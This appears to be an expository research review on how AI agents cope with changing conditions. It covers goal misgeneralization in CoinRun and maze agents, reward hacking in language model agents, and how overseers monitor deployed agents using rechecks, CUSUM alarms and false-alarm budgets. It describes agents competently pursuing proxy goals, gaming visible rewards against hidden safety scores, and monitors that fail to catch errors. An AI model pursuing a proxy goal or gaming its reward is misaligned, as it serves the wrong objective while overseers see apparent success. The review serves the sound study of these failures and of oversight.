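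The most direct way to check for a change is to repeat an old test, since a different payoff for the same case means the rule has changed. GPT-6 Sol ran 99 tests per episode on average but repeated only about seven old ones, and GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one. Models tended to identify more of the change in episodes where they repeated more tests. The bandit algorithms described earlier mostly determine how often to retry a rejected option, but these agents also had to choose the most informative test.

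### When a familiar command fails

Software often gives clearer evidence of a change, such as an error message, than a falling score does, but agents have still struggled to adapt. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) disabled functions that agents tried to use, but always left another way to get the answer. Models of that time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had difficulty forming a backup plan.

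Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested newer models on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. Their system, AGNI, starts from a successful solution and looks for a condition the solution depends on, such as being able to write files to a certain folder. It then changes the computer so that the condition no longer holds, for instance by making the folder read-only. The instruction and the grading stay the same. AGNI keeps the altered task only if the original solution now fails, a revised one works, and GPT-5.5 solves the task at least once without being told about the change in advance. Because the goal never changes, an agent that doesn't adapt fails at the task rather than competently pursuing a proxy goal.

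Seven models attempted every task five times. The table gives their success rates on Endless Terminals, the source of 140 of the task pairs, and on Terminal-Bench 2, the source of 87.

| Model | Endless Terminals, original | Endless Terminals, altered | Terminal-Bench 2, original | Terminal-Bench 2, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 88.8% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 75.9% | 46.6% |
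| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 73.8% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 28.0% | 13.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 40.0% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 21.1% | 6.9% |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 56.2% | 39.8% |

Every model did worse on the altered tasks, and success on the original tasks did not reliably predict how much worse. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original Endless Terminals tasks but scored about 12 points below them on the altered versions. More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success on altered tasks rose from 41.5% at its lowest reasoning setting to 61.9% at its highest, while Kimi-2.6 did best at a medium setting.

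To check whether the altered Endless Terminals tasks were harder even for agents that knew about the change, Singh and colleagues told the agents exactly what had changed, but not how to deal with it. This recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in discovering the change and rethinking the plan midway, and the rest in carrying out the altered task.

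They then used GPT-5.5 to judge how far each attempt got. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized a change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of attempts and revised its strategy in 77.5%, while Grok-4.20 diagnosed the cause in 55.3% and revised its strategy in 47.1%. After recognizing a change, GPT-5.5 almost always revised its strategy, but Grok-4.20 did so only about 59% of the time. Weaker models more often repeated the approach that had just failed and gave up sooner.

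Newer models can also fail to use what they discover. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) placed eight models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in two simulated worlds with hidden rules. Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both, but models that discovered a rule didn't always use it.

GPT-5.5 had some advantages in AGNI. It built the altered tasks, and the filter removed any it could never solve. It also judged the attempts, and it may recognize a diagnosis more easily when the wording resembles its own. The changes still affected other models' strategies. In at least 90.7% of attempts, the agent interacted with the part of the computer that had changed.

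An operator usually can't tell an agent exactly what will change, but can warn it that something might. In *RoboThink* (2026), a language-model agent watches a robot and describes any disturbance to the program that controls its movements. When the disturbance reversed partway through a task, the robot succeeded 71% of the time with the agent and 9% without it. The agent needed only one extra sentence in its prompt, saying the disturbance might change. In a harder test, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent and an unexpected event during each task, success rose only from 4% to 20%. The models in the planet game were also warned, so a warning isn't always enough.

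### Notes that outlive the facts

An agent that does similar work repeatedly can save notes instead of solving each problem from scratch. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, tested what happens when those notes go out of date. Their agent used Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough to run on two consumer graphics cards, and worked with simulated apps for payments, contacts, music and email.

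For example, the agent looks up a phone number, finds that it belongs to a friend of the user, sends the friend money and saves a note of the payment details. Later, the number passes to someone else. The agent faced each task six times. In one version of the experiment, the data changed after the third time with no sign of the change.

On the main 700 tasks, notes raised success from 72.4% to 83.4% when nothing changed. After a silent change, the agent succeeded 18.4% of the time with notes and 68.9% without them. Whenever it had a saved answer that the change had made wrong, it gave that answer. On tasks that required an action, the agent with notes acted on the wrong target in 143 of 849 attempts, for instance by paying a stranger, while without notes it did so once. The notes still raised the share of these tasks that it completed from 37.1% to 43.3%, so someone who looked only at completed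 tasks would have thought the notes were helping.

An agent that fails while it has an outdated note might have failed without it. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) warns that a mismatch between a stored procedure and the task doesn't by itself show that the procedure did harm. Ren and Zhang address this by running the same tasks with and without notes, and with and without a change.

It is still a worst case, because the change made the saved answer wrong in every task. In ordinary use, only some notes go out of date. At these success rates, notes would help overall if fewer than about 18% were wrong. The acceptable share of wrong notes should be much lower for payments, since paying a stranger is worse than failing to pay.

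Ren and Zhang propose storing the facts behind each note and checking them before using the note again, for example by looking up who owns the phone number. With these checks, the agent succeeded 80.7% of the time when nothing changed and 70.6% after a change, and it acted on the wrong target once. But people had designed the checks for these kinds of task. When the model wrote its own checks for unfamiliar tasks, it succeeded 55.9% of the time after a change, about the same as with no notes.

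If an agent saves only a conclusion, the facts behind it can be hard to recover. Run and Ding argue that summaries are especially risky because they compress many observations into advice, which can still sound fluent and authoritative after it becomes false. They don't measure this effect, but it is plausible. For example, if an agent noted only that it should avoid a supplier, and not that the supplier delivered late three times in March, it couldn't tell from the note how old the evidence was. Users can also mislead agents by including outdated assumptions in their questions. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which a stored belief had become outdated, and found that models often accept such assumptions.

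### Running a shop for 180 days

In longer jobs, an agent also has to decide what to monitor. In *RetailBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had seven models run a simulated supermarket for up to 180 days. The agents set prices and ordered stock while suppliers, demand and the news changed. Each shop started with 30,000 in cash and paid 600 a day in rent, so a shop that sold nothing could last 50 days.

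GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed all 180 days. The other five models, including Grok-4.3 and Kimi-K2.6, lasted 58 to 130 days. GPT-5.5 finished with the highest net worth of any model, 24,351, which was less than it started with. A hand-written policy that could see information hidden from the agents reached 131,510. The model results are from each model's best run, so typical results were probably worse.

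The agents checked or acted on fewer than eight products a day on average, although the more successful shops sold over 30 kinds a day. They chose the cheapest supplier 55.6% of the time and the highest-quality one only 21.5% of the time, even though poor quality led to returns and bad reviews.

RetailBench doesn't show how much of this failure came from changing conditions, because it doesn't include a shop where they stayed the same for comparison. An agent could do badly just by setting poor prices from the first day. But an agent that ignores most of its products will also be slow to notice when one of them stops selling or its supplier gets worse.

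In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) tested agents that searched a grid for keys while hazards spread, observations contained errors and actions became less reliable. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest success rates on both the smallest grid (50%) and the largest (38%). The main results don't separate the effect of changing conditions from that of the other difficulties.

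### What training changes

Run and Ding argue that a model is unlikely to learn to discard old evidence if its training never includes evidence that was useful at first but later became wrong. The AGNI experiments give this some support. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 8,000 ordinary terminal tasks using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that favours attempts that do better than the model's other attempts at the same task. Success on original Endless Terminals tasks rose from 36.3% to 56.9%, but success on altered ones rose only from 7.1% to 11.1%, so the gap grew from 29.2 to 45.8 percentage points.

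With another training method, ECHO, the model reached 68.7% on original tasks and 26.3% on altered ones. The gap was still 42.4 points, but this measure is slightly misleading because a model that fails most of the original tasks can't have a large gap. The success rate on altered tasks was about 20% of the rate on original tasks both before training and after GRPO, but 38% after ECHO, so ordinary training can improve adaptation to some extent.

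Singh and colleagues then replaced half of the training tasks with altered versions of the other half and used GRPO again. Success on altered test tasks rose to 29.5%, and success on the original ones was 59.8%. Next, they had the model state the purpose of each action as it worked: to execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify. Adding this instruction after training raised success on altered tasks to 32.6%, and including it during training raised success to 37.9%. Success on the original tasks also rose, to 64.3%. Having to name a purpose may make the model less likely to repeat a failed command without checking why it failed.

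Three reward schemes gave extra rewards for particular patterns of these purposes. Two raised success on altered tasks by less than one point, and the third lowered it to 25.1%.

*Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) also reports that training under difficult conditions improves performance on ordinary tasks. Its method mixes clean runs with runs in which instructions or tools are unreliable, and makes the disturbances harder as the model becomes more robust.

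It is less clear how far these gains carry over to other kinds of task. Most of AGNI's evidence comes from test tasks drawn from the same collection as the training tasks and altered by the same system. On TB-Lite, a different and harder set, training on altered tasks raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on altered versions only from 2.7% to 5.0%. Singh and colleagues tried this training only on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. GPT-5.5 solved 74.5% of the altered Endless Terminals tasks without this training, almost twice the trained Qwen3-8B's best result, so a stronger model might gain much less.

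## When an agent keeps succeeding at the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralization, an agent learns a proxy goal that favours the same behaviour as the intended goal in training, then competently pursues that proxy in situations where the two differ. Its method still works but serves the wrong goal, whereas an agent whose usual command fails still has the right goal and only needs a new method.

### The coin that moved

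The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end. Then they put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. During training, running right had always earned the same reward as going to the coin, so the agent was never rewarded for telling the two apart.

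An agent like this can score well without having learned the intended goal. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment (*CoinRun*, 2023), their agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. But a program that only moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.5%, so the agent must have picked up most of its coins by accident. Shah, Varma and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022) found that their CoinRun agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible.

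Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. In training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following and collected one penalty after another. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random. When they turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck, which is a failure of skill and did much less damage.

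The agent's own success can cause the change. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent gathers apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy a monster on contact. They trained one agent in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are nearly always around. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it gathered fewer apples. Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps had experience of playing after the monsters were gone and didn't make this mistake.

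### When training can't tell two goals apart

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when this can happen. In their main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. Each maze layout is called a level.

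In a non-distinguishing level, every optimal way of pursuing the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. In a distinguishing level, some optimal way of pursuing the proxy goal loses more than C in true reward. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing. A proxy-distinguishing shift occurs when distinguishing levels make up a small share, α, of training and a larger share, β, of deployment.

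Standard training tries to maximize the average reward over the training levels. In practice it stops slightly short of the maximum, within some margin ε. If total rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the first theorem is:

if α ≤ ε, training can end with a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best true reward.

Suppose a mouse always goes to the corner. It loses nothing when the cheese is there and at most 1 when it isn't, so its average loss in training is at most α, the fraction of training mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. If that fraction is 1%, the average loss is at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.02 of the maximum could still produce this mouse. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of mazes after deployment, and the mouse loses more than 0.8 each time it misses the cheese, its average loss is more than 0.72.

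The theorem shows that such a policy is possible, but whether training will produce it depends on which behaviour the network learns most easily. More exact training would help if α is above zero, but not if the two goals never differ in training. In that case, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that even a training process that finds optimal policies may produce a capable agent with the unintended goal.

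The second theorem concerns a different training objective, minimax expected regret. A policy's regret in a level is the best true reward possible there minus the reward the policy gets. An adversary chooses the levels where regret is largest, and the policy is trained to make that regret as small as possible. If the mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary chooses levels where the cheese is somewhere else, even if such levels are rare in ordinary training. The mouse can reduce its worst regret only by learning to go to the cheese.

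Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible also earns within ε of the best true reward on any mix of levels. The mouse sees the whole maze, so some policy is optimal in every level and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore at most ε on average over any mix.

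This guarantee holds only if the adversary can produce the levels that matter and the reward is correct in them. If the designers' maze generator can't move the cheese, or the reward function mistakenly rewards reaching the corner, the theorem does not apply.

### Where minimax-regret training failed

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three simulated mazes. One had the cheese in the corner. In another, the cheese usually sat on a dish, so reaching the dish was the proxy goal. The third was based on a game in which Langosco and colleagues had found agents hoarding keys. The agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

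Agents trained in the ordinary way on a fixed mix of levels misgeneralized until levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one made up about 10% of the mix for the corner and keys tasks, and about 1% for the dish task. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of training levels helped greatly. A designer can't rely on one safe percentage for every task.

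The minimax-regret methods did better in most cases. One of them stores levels with high regret and trains on them again. Another, called ACCEL, also creates new levels by making small changes to the stored ones. Both depend on the best possible reward in a level, which they estimate from the highest reward the agent has earned there. With the cheese in the corner, every version generalized correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact best reward, it was robust in all three mazes even if only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

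But no method could replay levels that never came up. When the original mix had no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its changes could create some. With estimated rewards, it also did worse than ordinary training on the keys and chests. An agent rarely earns much by chance in a level with only three chests, so its best past result was probably far below what was possible. This made its regret look small, and the adversary passed over the levels the agent most needed.

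### How this differs from edge decay

The mouse's rule still gets it to the corner as reliably as ever, unlike a trading rule that has stopped being profitable. The mouse never had the intended goal of reaching the cheese, and it succeeded only while the cheese stayed in the corner.

| | Edge decay | Goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | How well the strategy's actions pay, compared with the alternatives | How often the proxy goal and the intended goal require different actions |
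| Does skill survive? | The rule may run as designed, but its choices no longer beat the alternative | Yes, in the service of the proxy goal |
| Feedback after deployment | A trader sees her gains and losses | A policy with fixed weights often gets none |
| What a monitor of the proxy shows | Possibly nothing wrong, as when a value fund still buys cheap shares | Success, because the mouse still reaches the corner |
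| What a monitor of the intended outcome shows | Lower returns, though noise can hide them for years | Less cheese |

The choice of what to measure can matter more than the choice of detector. Suppose a CoinRun agent gets the coin in 95% of levels before the coin moves and in 59% afterwards. A CUSUM designed for that drop would rise by an average of about 0.58 per level after the move, reaching a threshold of 9.2 after about 16 levels. The same detector would have no drop to detect if it tracked only whether the agent survived the obstacles. Similarly, a value fund that tracked only how cheap its shares were could report perfect results after losing its edge.

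An overseer can therefore detect either failure from falling results only by measuring the intended outcome. A second measure, such as how often the agent dies, helps to tell the two failures apart. If the agent collects fewer coins and also dies more often, it has probably lost some skill. If it collects fewer coins but survives as often as before, the overseer should suspect that it is pursuing the wrong goal.

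The analogy with trading is weakest on feedback. A trader who loses money gets feedback on the very thing she cares about. The game calculated the CoinRun agent's reward during training, but after deployment there may be nobody to count the coins. Even if there is, a frozen policy can't learn from the count.

An agent can also receive the right feedback and fail to use it. The agent that visited spheres could see its penalties, but its partner had never been wrong in training, so the agent had never needed to stop following it. Run and Ding's argument about how language models are trained applies here too.

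Continued learning helps if the reward reflects the true goal and the damage is reversible. Shah and colleagues let an agent learn without interruption in a world where it earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left. As it became skilled, it cut down nearly all of them, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers changed the world so that the trees could die out completely, the agent drove them to extinction, which left it nothing to learn from.

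When the reward is only a proxy for the real goal, more learning can make things worse. A trader paid for the volume of her trades, for example, would get better at the wrong thing. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests in simple text games where the visible reward differed from a hidden score for safe behaviour. In models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, training on the visible reward widened the gap between the two, and prompting the models to explore more didn't solve the problem.

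The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this kind of failure goal misspecification, because the developer or user supplied a faulty goal. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is correct but fits more than one goal. The two problems need different remedies. Training the CoinRun agent with correct rewards on levels where the coin has been moved would teach it to pursue the coin, whereas more training on a faulty reward repeats the original mistake.

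### Is it just distribution shift?

A program that learned to recognize cows from photographs of grassy fields may fail to recognize a cow on sand because it relied on the grass, but nobody would say that finding grass was its goal. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) uses this example in proposing to treat alignment as a generalization problem, in which developers keep some stand-ins for the true objective out of training and test the system against them. Someone who takes this view could object that the CoinRun agent also just relied on the wrong feature, and that describing its failure in terms of goals adds nothing to the ordinary idea of distribution shift.

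Shah and colleagues' definition is open to this objection because it requires the agent's behaviour to be consistent with a goal, but not that the agent represents one internally. They even include a skin cancer classifier that responded to the rulers in medical photographs.

Langosco and colleagues accept that goal misgeneralization is one type of failure under distribution shift, but argue that it deserves separate attention because an agent that stays competent can do more harm than one that breaks down. The agent that followed the wrong partner, for example, would have lost less by standing still.

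Talking about an agent's goals can also help us predict what it will do next. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to go to the wall at the end. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going through. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest value just before the wall, so it had learned a different proxy from the part that chooses actions.

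In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran a broader test on 108 agents, each trained to reach one or two kinds of object in a maze. They offered each agent pairs drawn from 24 objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen. For each agent, they used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a score. The scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Training hadn't required the agents to be this consistent. But a network that headed for whatever looked most like its training object would also pass the test, so the result is better evidence that goals describe the agents' behaviour than that the networks contain goals.

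A description of an agent's goal can also be too simple. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines an agent that went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner where the cheese used to be in others. Three measures of distance predicted which it would do with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. Being visually close to the cheese seemed to make the agent pursue it. An overseer who assumed the agent's goal was the corner would have been wrong in most of those mazes.

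The objection is right about the cause and about one remedy, more varied training. Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it wherever it was placed. But an overseer who expects distribution shift to make a system clumsy or confused won't be looking for one that competently pursues the wrong goal.

### Asking for help

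If an agent could recognize unfamiliar situations, it could hand control to an expert before making a mistake. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea in CoinRun. The expert was a second agent, trained with the coin in random places. The first agent asked for help when it was unusually uncertain about its next action.

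Help improved the agent's results, but the agent usually asked for it too late. It rarely asked when it reached the misplaced coin and asked most often at the far wall, after it had run past the coin. Asking just as often but at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some of that help came early enough to matter.

Trinh and colleagues then used a program that looks for unusual images. It did better with the agent's internal representation of the scene than with the raw picture, but even then it only matched asking at random. To find out what was missing, they trained two more programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask. The one given the raw picture asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when none was. The one given only the agent's internal representation tended to ask near ledges, and it asked less often when a coin was visible (6.1%)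 than when none was (13.4%), so the agent seems not to have represented the coin at all.

Unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of a wrong goal. An agent with a proxy goal can still be certain about what to do in a new situation. If its goal is to run right, for example, moving the coin doesn't make that any harder. The important difference can also be tiny, since a coin takes up only a few pixels while a harmless new background fills the screen. Sometimes nothing in the level is new, because a level with 10 keys and 3 chests contains the same kinds of objects as one with 3 keys and 10 chests.

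Later work hasn't removed this difficulty. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand over control, in 19 environments. None was consistently best, and all fell far short of the best possible policy. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives a theoretical guarantee that an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. The guarantee assumes that there is a measure of how similar two situations are, and that what the agent knows about one situation carries over to similar ones. If the measure treats two levels as nearly identical because only the coin has moved, the agent won't ask for help.

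When two goals both fit an agent's training but call for different actions, the agent could instead ask a person which to pursue. Armstrong and colleagues built a system that looked at unrewarded test levels and produced two candidate goals, roughly "get the coin" and "go right". A person chose between them by comparing two pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, up from 59.1%. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals, with no human choice, reached 65.4%. The method is proprietary and the results come from a single game, so it is hard to know how well it would work with hundreds of plausible goals.

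Another option is to read the policy before deployment. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trained agents whose policies are small decision trees, averaging about 50 nodes. In a grid with lava, a reader could see from the tree that the agent had not learned to seek the goal. The agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved, so its skill may not have carried over to the new layout. This kind of inspection is much harder with a large neural network, which has no short list of rules to read.

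### Language models

A language model can misgeneralize from a handful of examples, without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten conversations in which it asked for the values of two unknowns and then worked out a sum. When they gave it 6 + 2, it often asked what 6 was. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering.

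Newer evidence mostly concerns related failures. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses goal misgeneralization alongside emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, makes a model behave badly on many others. In both cases, the model applies what it learned well beyond its training examples. But emergent misalignment is weak evidence about how often correct feedback produces a wrong goal, because a model trained to give harmful advice has received bad feedback, while the CoinRun agent's feedback was correct.

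Developers also train language models in several stages, and a later stage may not erase what an earlier one taught. When Brown and Young trained agents to seek one object and then another, the agents kept some preference for the first object's features. If the two objects shared a feature, such as colour, the agents learned to value the second object's new feature much less, and reversing the order of training could change their final preferences considerably. These were small networks in simple mazes, and nobody knows how far the pattern extends to large models. Still, a developer who finds a proxy goal and retrains the model should test it again in situations where the old and new goals lead to different behaviour, because a model that kept the old goal could still do well in the others.

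## How overseers can monitor a deployed strategy

An overseer is the person or body that can pause, correct or replace a strategy in use. Suppose an online shop uses a software agent to decide 1,000 refund requests a day, and about 5% of its decisions are wrong. The shop's manager wants to know if the error rate rises.

### Setting up the monitoring

She first needs a measure of success that the agent doesn't produce. The agent may mark 98% of requests as resolved, but it would do that whether or not its decisions were right. Her staff could recheck 50 requests a day, picked at random, without seeing what the agent decided. This would reveal both an ordinary decline and an agent that had learned to close requests quickly instead of correctly. It would mostly miss rare errors. If one decision in 10,000 is disastrous, the agent makes one every ten days, but the staff will see one only about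 every 200 days. They should also recheck all large refunds and follow up on complaints.

Next, she lists what the strategy depends on. For example, the agent's instructions must match the current returns policy, and the delivery company's records must be accurate. If the delivery company changes its tracking system, she can review the agent that day instead of waiting for errors to accumulate. The list won't include assumptions that nobody noticed, and some broken assumptions will turn out to be harmless.

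She also has to choose how often she will accept a false alarm. Suppose the error rate rises to 7.5%, adding 25 mistakes a day. With 50 rechecks a day, a CUSUM that gives a false alarm about once a decade takes about three weeks on average to detect the rise. By then the agent has made about 500 extra mistakes. Rechecking every decision would cut the delay to under two days and the extra mistakes to about 40, but it would take 20 times as much work. An alarm designed for this rise would be slow to detect a smaller one.

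She can't tell from random rechecks whether the agent or the customers have changed, so she schedules other checks too. Once a month, she could give the agent the same set of old requests. If its answers change, the agent has changed, perhaps because a supplier has updated the model. This test can't detect a new kind of fraud, because the old requests don't contain any. It also can't show whether another system has become better, so she needs a probe for that, such as sending 1% of requests to a rival system. A fault that begins just after a monthly check can go unnoticed for a month.

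Finally, she decides in advance how to respond to each alarm, as an investor does with exit conditions. She could add a lower threshold that gives a false alarm about every ten weeks and detects the rise after about a week. When the total reaches it, her staff recheck 200 requests a day until the total falls back to zero. If the total reaches the higher threshold instead, she limits the agent to small refunds or returns the work to her staff. With this extra checking, the higher alarm comes after about 11 days instead of three weeks, and the number of extra mistakes falls from about 500 to fewer than 300. Frequent false alarms at the lower threshold are tolerable because they lead only to rechecking. But the plan depends on staff being able to take over, and those who haven't decided a refund for two years may be slow or out of practice.

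### False alarms across many systems

The CUSUM with a threshold of 3 gives one false alarm in 32 years for a single trading rule. An overseer monitoring 100 independent rules this way would get about three false alarms a year.

Three false alarms a year may be acceptable if real failures are common. If each system fails once in ten years on average, about ten real failures a year will set off alarms, and roughly three quarters of all alarms will be real. If each fails once in 200 years, only about 14% of alarms will be real, and the overseer may stop taking them seriously.

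An overseer can reduce false alarms with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the total number she will accept by the number of systems. For the whole group to give one false alarm in 32 years, each system may give only one in 3,200 years. The CUSUM threshold for each trading rule then rises from 3 to 7.4, and the average delay in detecting a lost edge rises from 4.1 years to 12.8. If she accepts one false alarm a year across the group, the average delay is 6.1 years.

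The same correction delays detection much less when results arrive quickly. If a model's error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, detecting the change while making false alarms a hundred times rarer requires about 100 more labelled cases. For an owner who gets 1,000 labels a day, that adds about two and a half hours.

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly calculated how many labelled examples are needed to certify a safety gate, which releases a model's output only when it seems reliable. Suppose 5% of the outputs that pass a gate are wrong, and its operator wants to certify that the error rate is below 10%. She needs 179 labelled examples to have an 80% chance of obtaining the certificate. If she wants separate certificates for 5, 50 or 500 groups of users, with at most a 5% chance that any of them is false, she needs 287, 450 or 600 examples per group, respectively.

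The distance between the true error rate and the limit matters far more. With 50 groups and a true error rate of 9% instead of 5%, each group needs 13,407 examples. A monitor has the same difficulty with a system that normally performs close to the worst level its overseer will tolerate.

An overseer can allow some strategies more false alarms than others. Suppose she accepts one false alarm a year across 100 trading rules, and one rule controls most of the money. If she allows that rule a false alarm every two years, its detection delay falls from 6.1 years to 0.9, while the delay for the other 99 rises from 6.1 to only 7.3. Priye and colleagues tested the same idea on their gates by dividing the allowance for false certificates unequally. This increased the share of outputs that the gates could release with a certificate by an average of 3.8 percentage points when the true error rates were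 known. The increase was 1.1 points when the rates had to be estimated from noisy data.

She can also look for failures that many systems share. If all 100 rules lose their edge at once, and their random gains and losses are independent, a CUSUM on their combined return detects the failure in less than seven weeks, with one false alarm in 32 years. The combined test would not help her find a single failed rule, because the other 99 would hide its losses.

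### Damage before the alarm

A monitor that counts errors can't raise an alarm until there are errors to count. Priye and colleagues measured how well a gate, which decides whether to release each answer, and its monitor coped with changing conditions. They used a dataset of requests that people might make to a digital assistant. The gate's precision, the share of released answers that were correct, had to be at least 90%. Its coverage is the share of requests for which it releases an answer.

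One set of tests increased the proportion of requests that the assistant wasn't designed to handle. When it reached 30%, the old gate's precision fell to 0.753. Reweighting the calibration data to match the new mix of requests and then resetting the gate restored precision to 0.935, but coverage was only 0.455, so the assistant left more than half of the requests unanswered. That result also required knowing the new mix exactly. With an estimated mix, coverage was 0.687, but precision was 0.867, below the target.

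In other tests, Priye and colleagues changed which answers were correct, so that some of the model's confident correct answers became errors. Reweighting can't correct this, because the mix of requests stayed the same. With 5% of those answers affected, new labels restored precision to 0.913, at a coverage of 0.517. With 10% affected, the gate could no longer obtain a certificate and released nothing.

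The monitor labelled 5% of the traffic and checked two signals at 40 points. When the change affected 2.5% of confident correct answers, it raised an alarm within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. One reason is that its Bonferroni correction held each check to a strict standard. This result comes from one monitor on one dataset, and a CUSUM might have done better. But an operator who relied on this monitor would usually have kept releasing wrong answers throughout the test.

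Since detection takes time, the overseer should also limit how much damage a strategy can do before an alarm. The shop could cap the refunds the agent may approve in a day, or try each new version on a few customers first. It could also wait three days before paying refunds, so that staff could cancel them after a sudden, obvious failure. The wait would do little against a slow buildup of 25 extra mistakes a day.

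### A heart surgery score that went out of date

Surgeons have used a formula called EuroSCORE, derived from operations performed in 1995, to estimate a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery. *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery* (Hickey et al., 2013) compared its predictions with patients' outcomes in 317,292 operations in England and Wales between April 2001 and March 2011.

Patients became older during those ten years, and the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. But the share who died in hospital fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths fell from about three quarters to 37% because the formula had not allowed for improvements in care.

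Hickey and colleagues could see the decline because hospitals reported deaths to a national database. A monitor that checked only how well the score ranked patients would probably have missed it, because throughout the period, patients who died had higher scores than patients who survived in about 79% to 85% of pairs.

The outdated predictions could also hide poor care. By 2011, a hospital with a 5.6% death rate, twice the average, would still have had about a quarter fewer deaths than the score predicted for typical patients. EuroSCORE's developers published a replacement in 2012, after the original had overstated risk for at least a decade.

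### When predictions change the outcome

Comparing predictions with outcomes can mislead an overseer if people act on the predictions. Suppose 1,000 patients enter a hospital and 100 of them would become dangerously ill without extra care. A model flags 150 patients, including 80 of those 100. If nobody acted on the warnings, 53% of the flagged patients would become dangerously ill, and the model would have identified 80% of the patients who did.

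Now suppose the nurses treat everyone the model flags and prevent 60 of the 80 cases. Only 13% of flagged patients then become dangerously ill, and the model appears to have identified only half of the 40 remaining cases. A monitor would report a severe decline, although the model's warnings are as good as before. Retraining on these records could make the model worse, because it would learn to rate patients like those the nurses saved as low risk.

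A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. If a lender charges a borrower more because a model rates him as risky, the higher payments may cause him to default. The prediction then looks correct, and monitoring shows that the model is working well.

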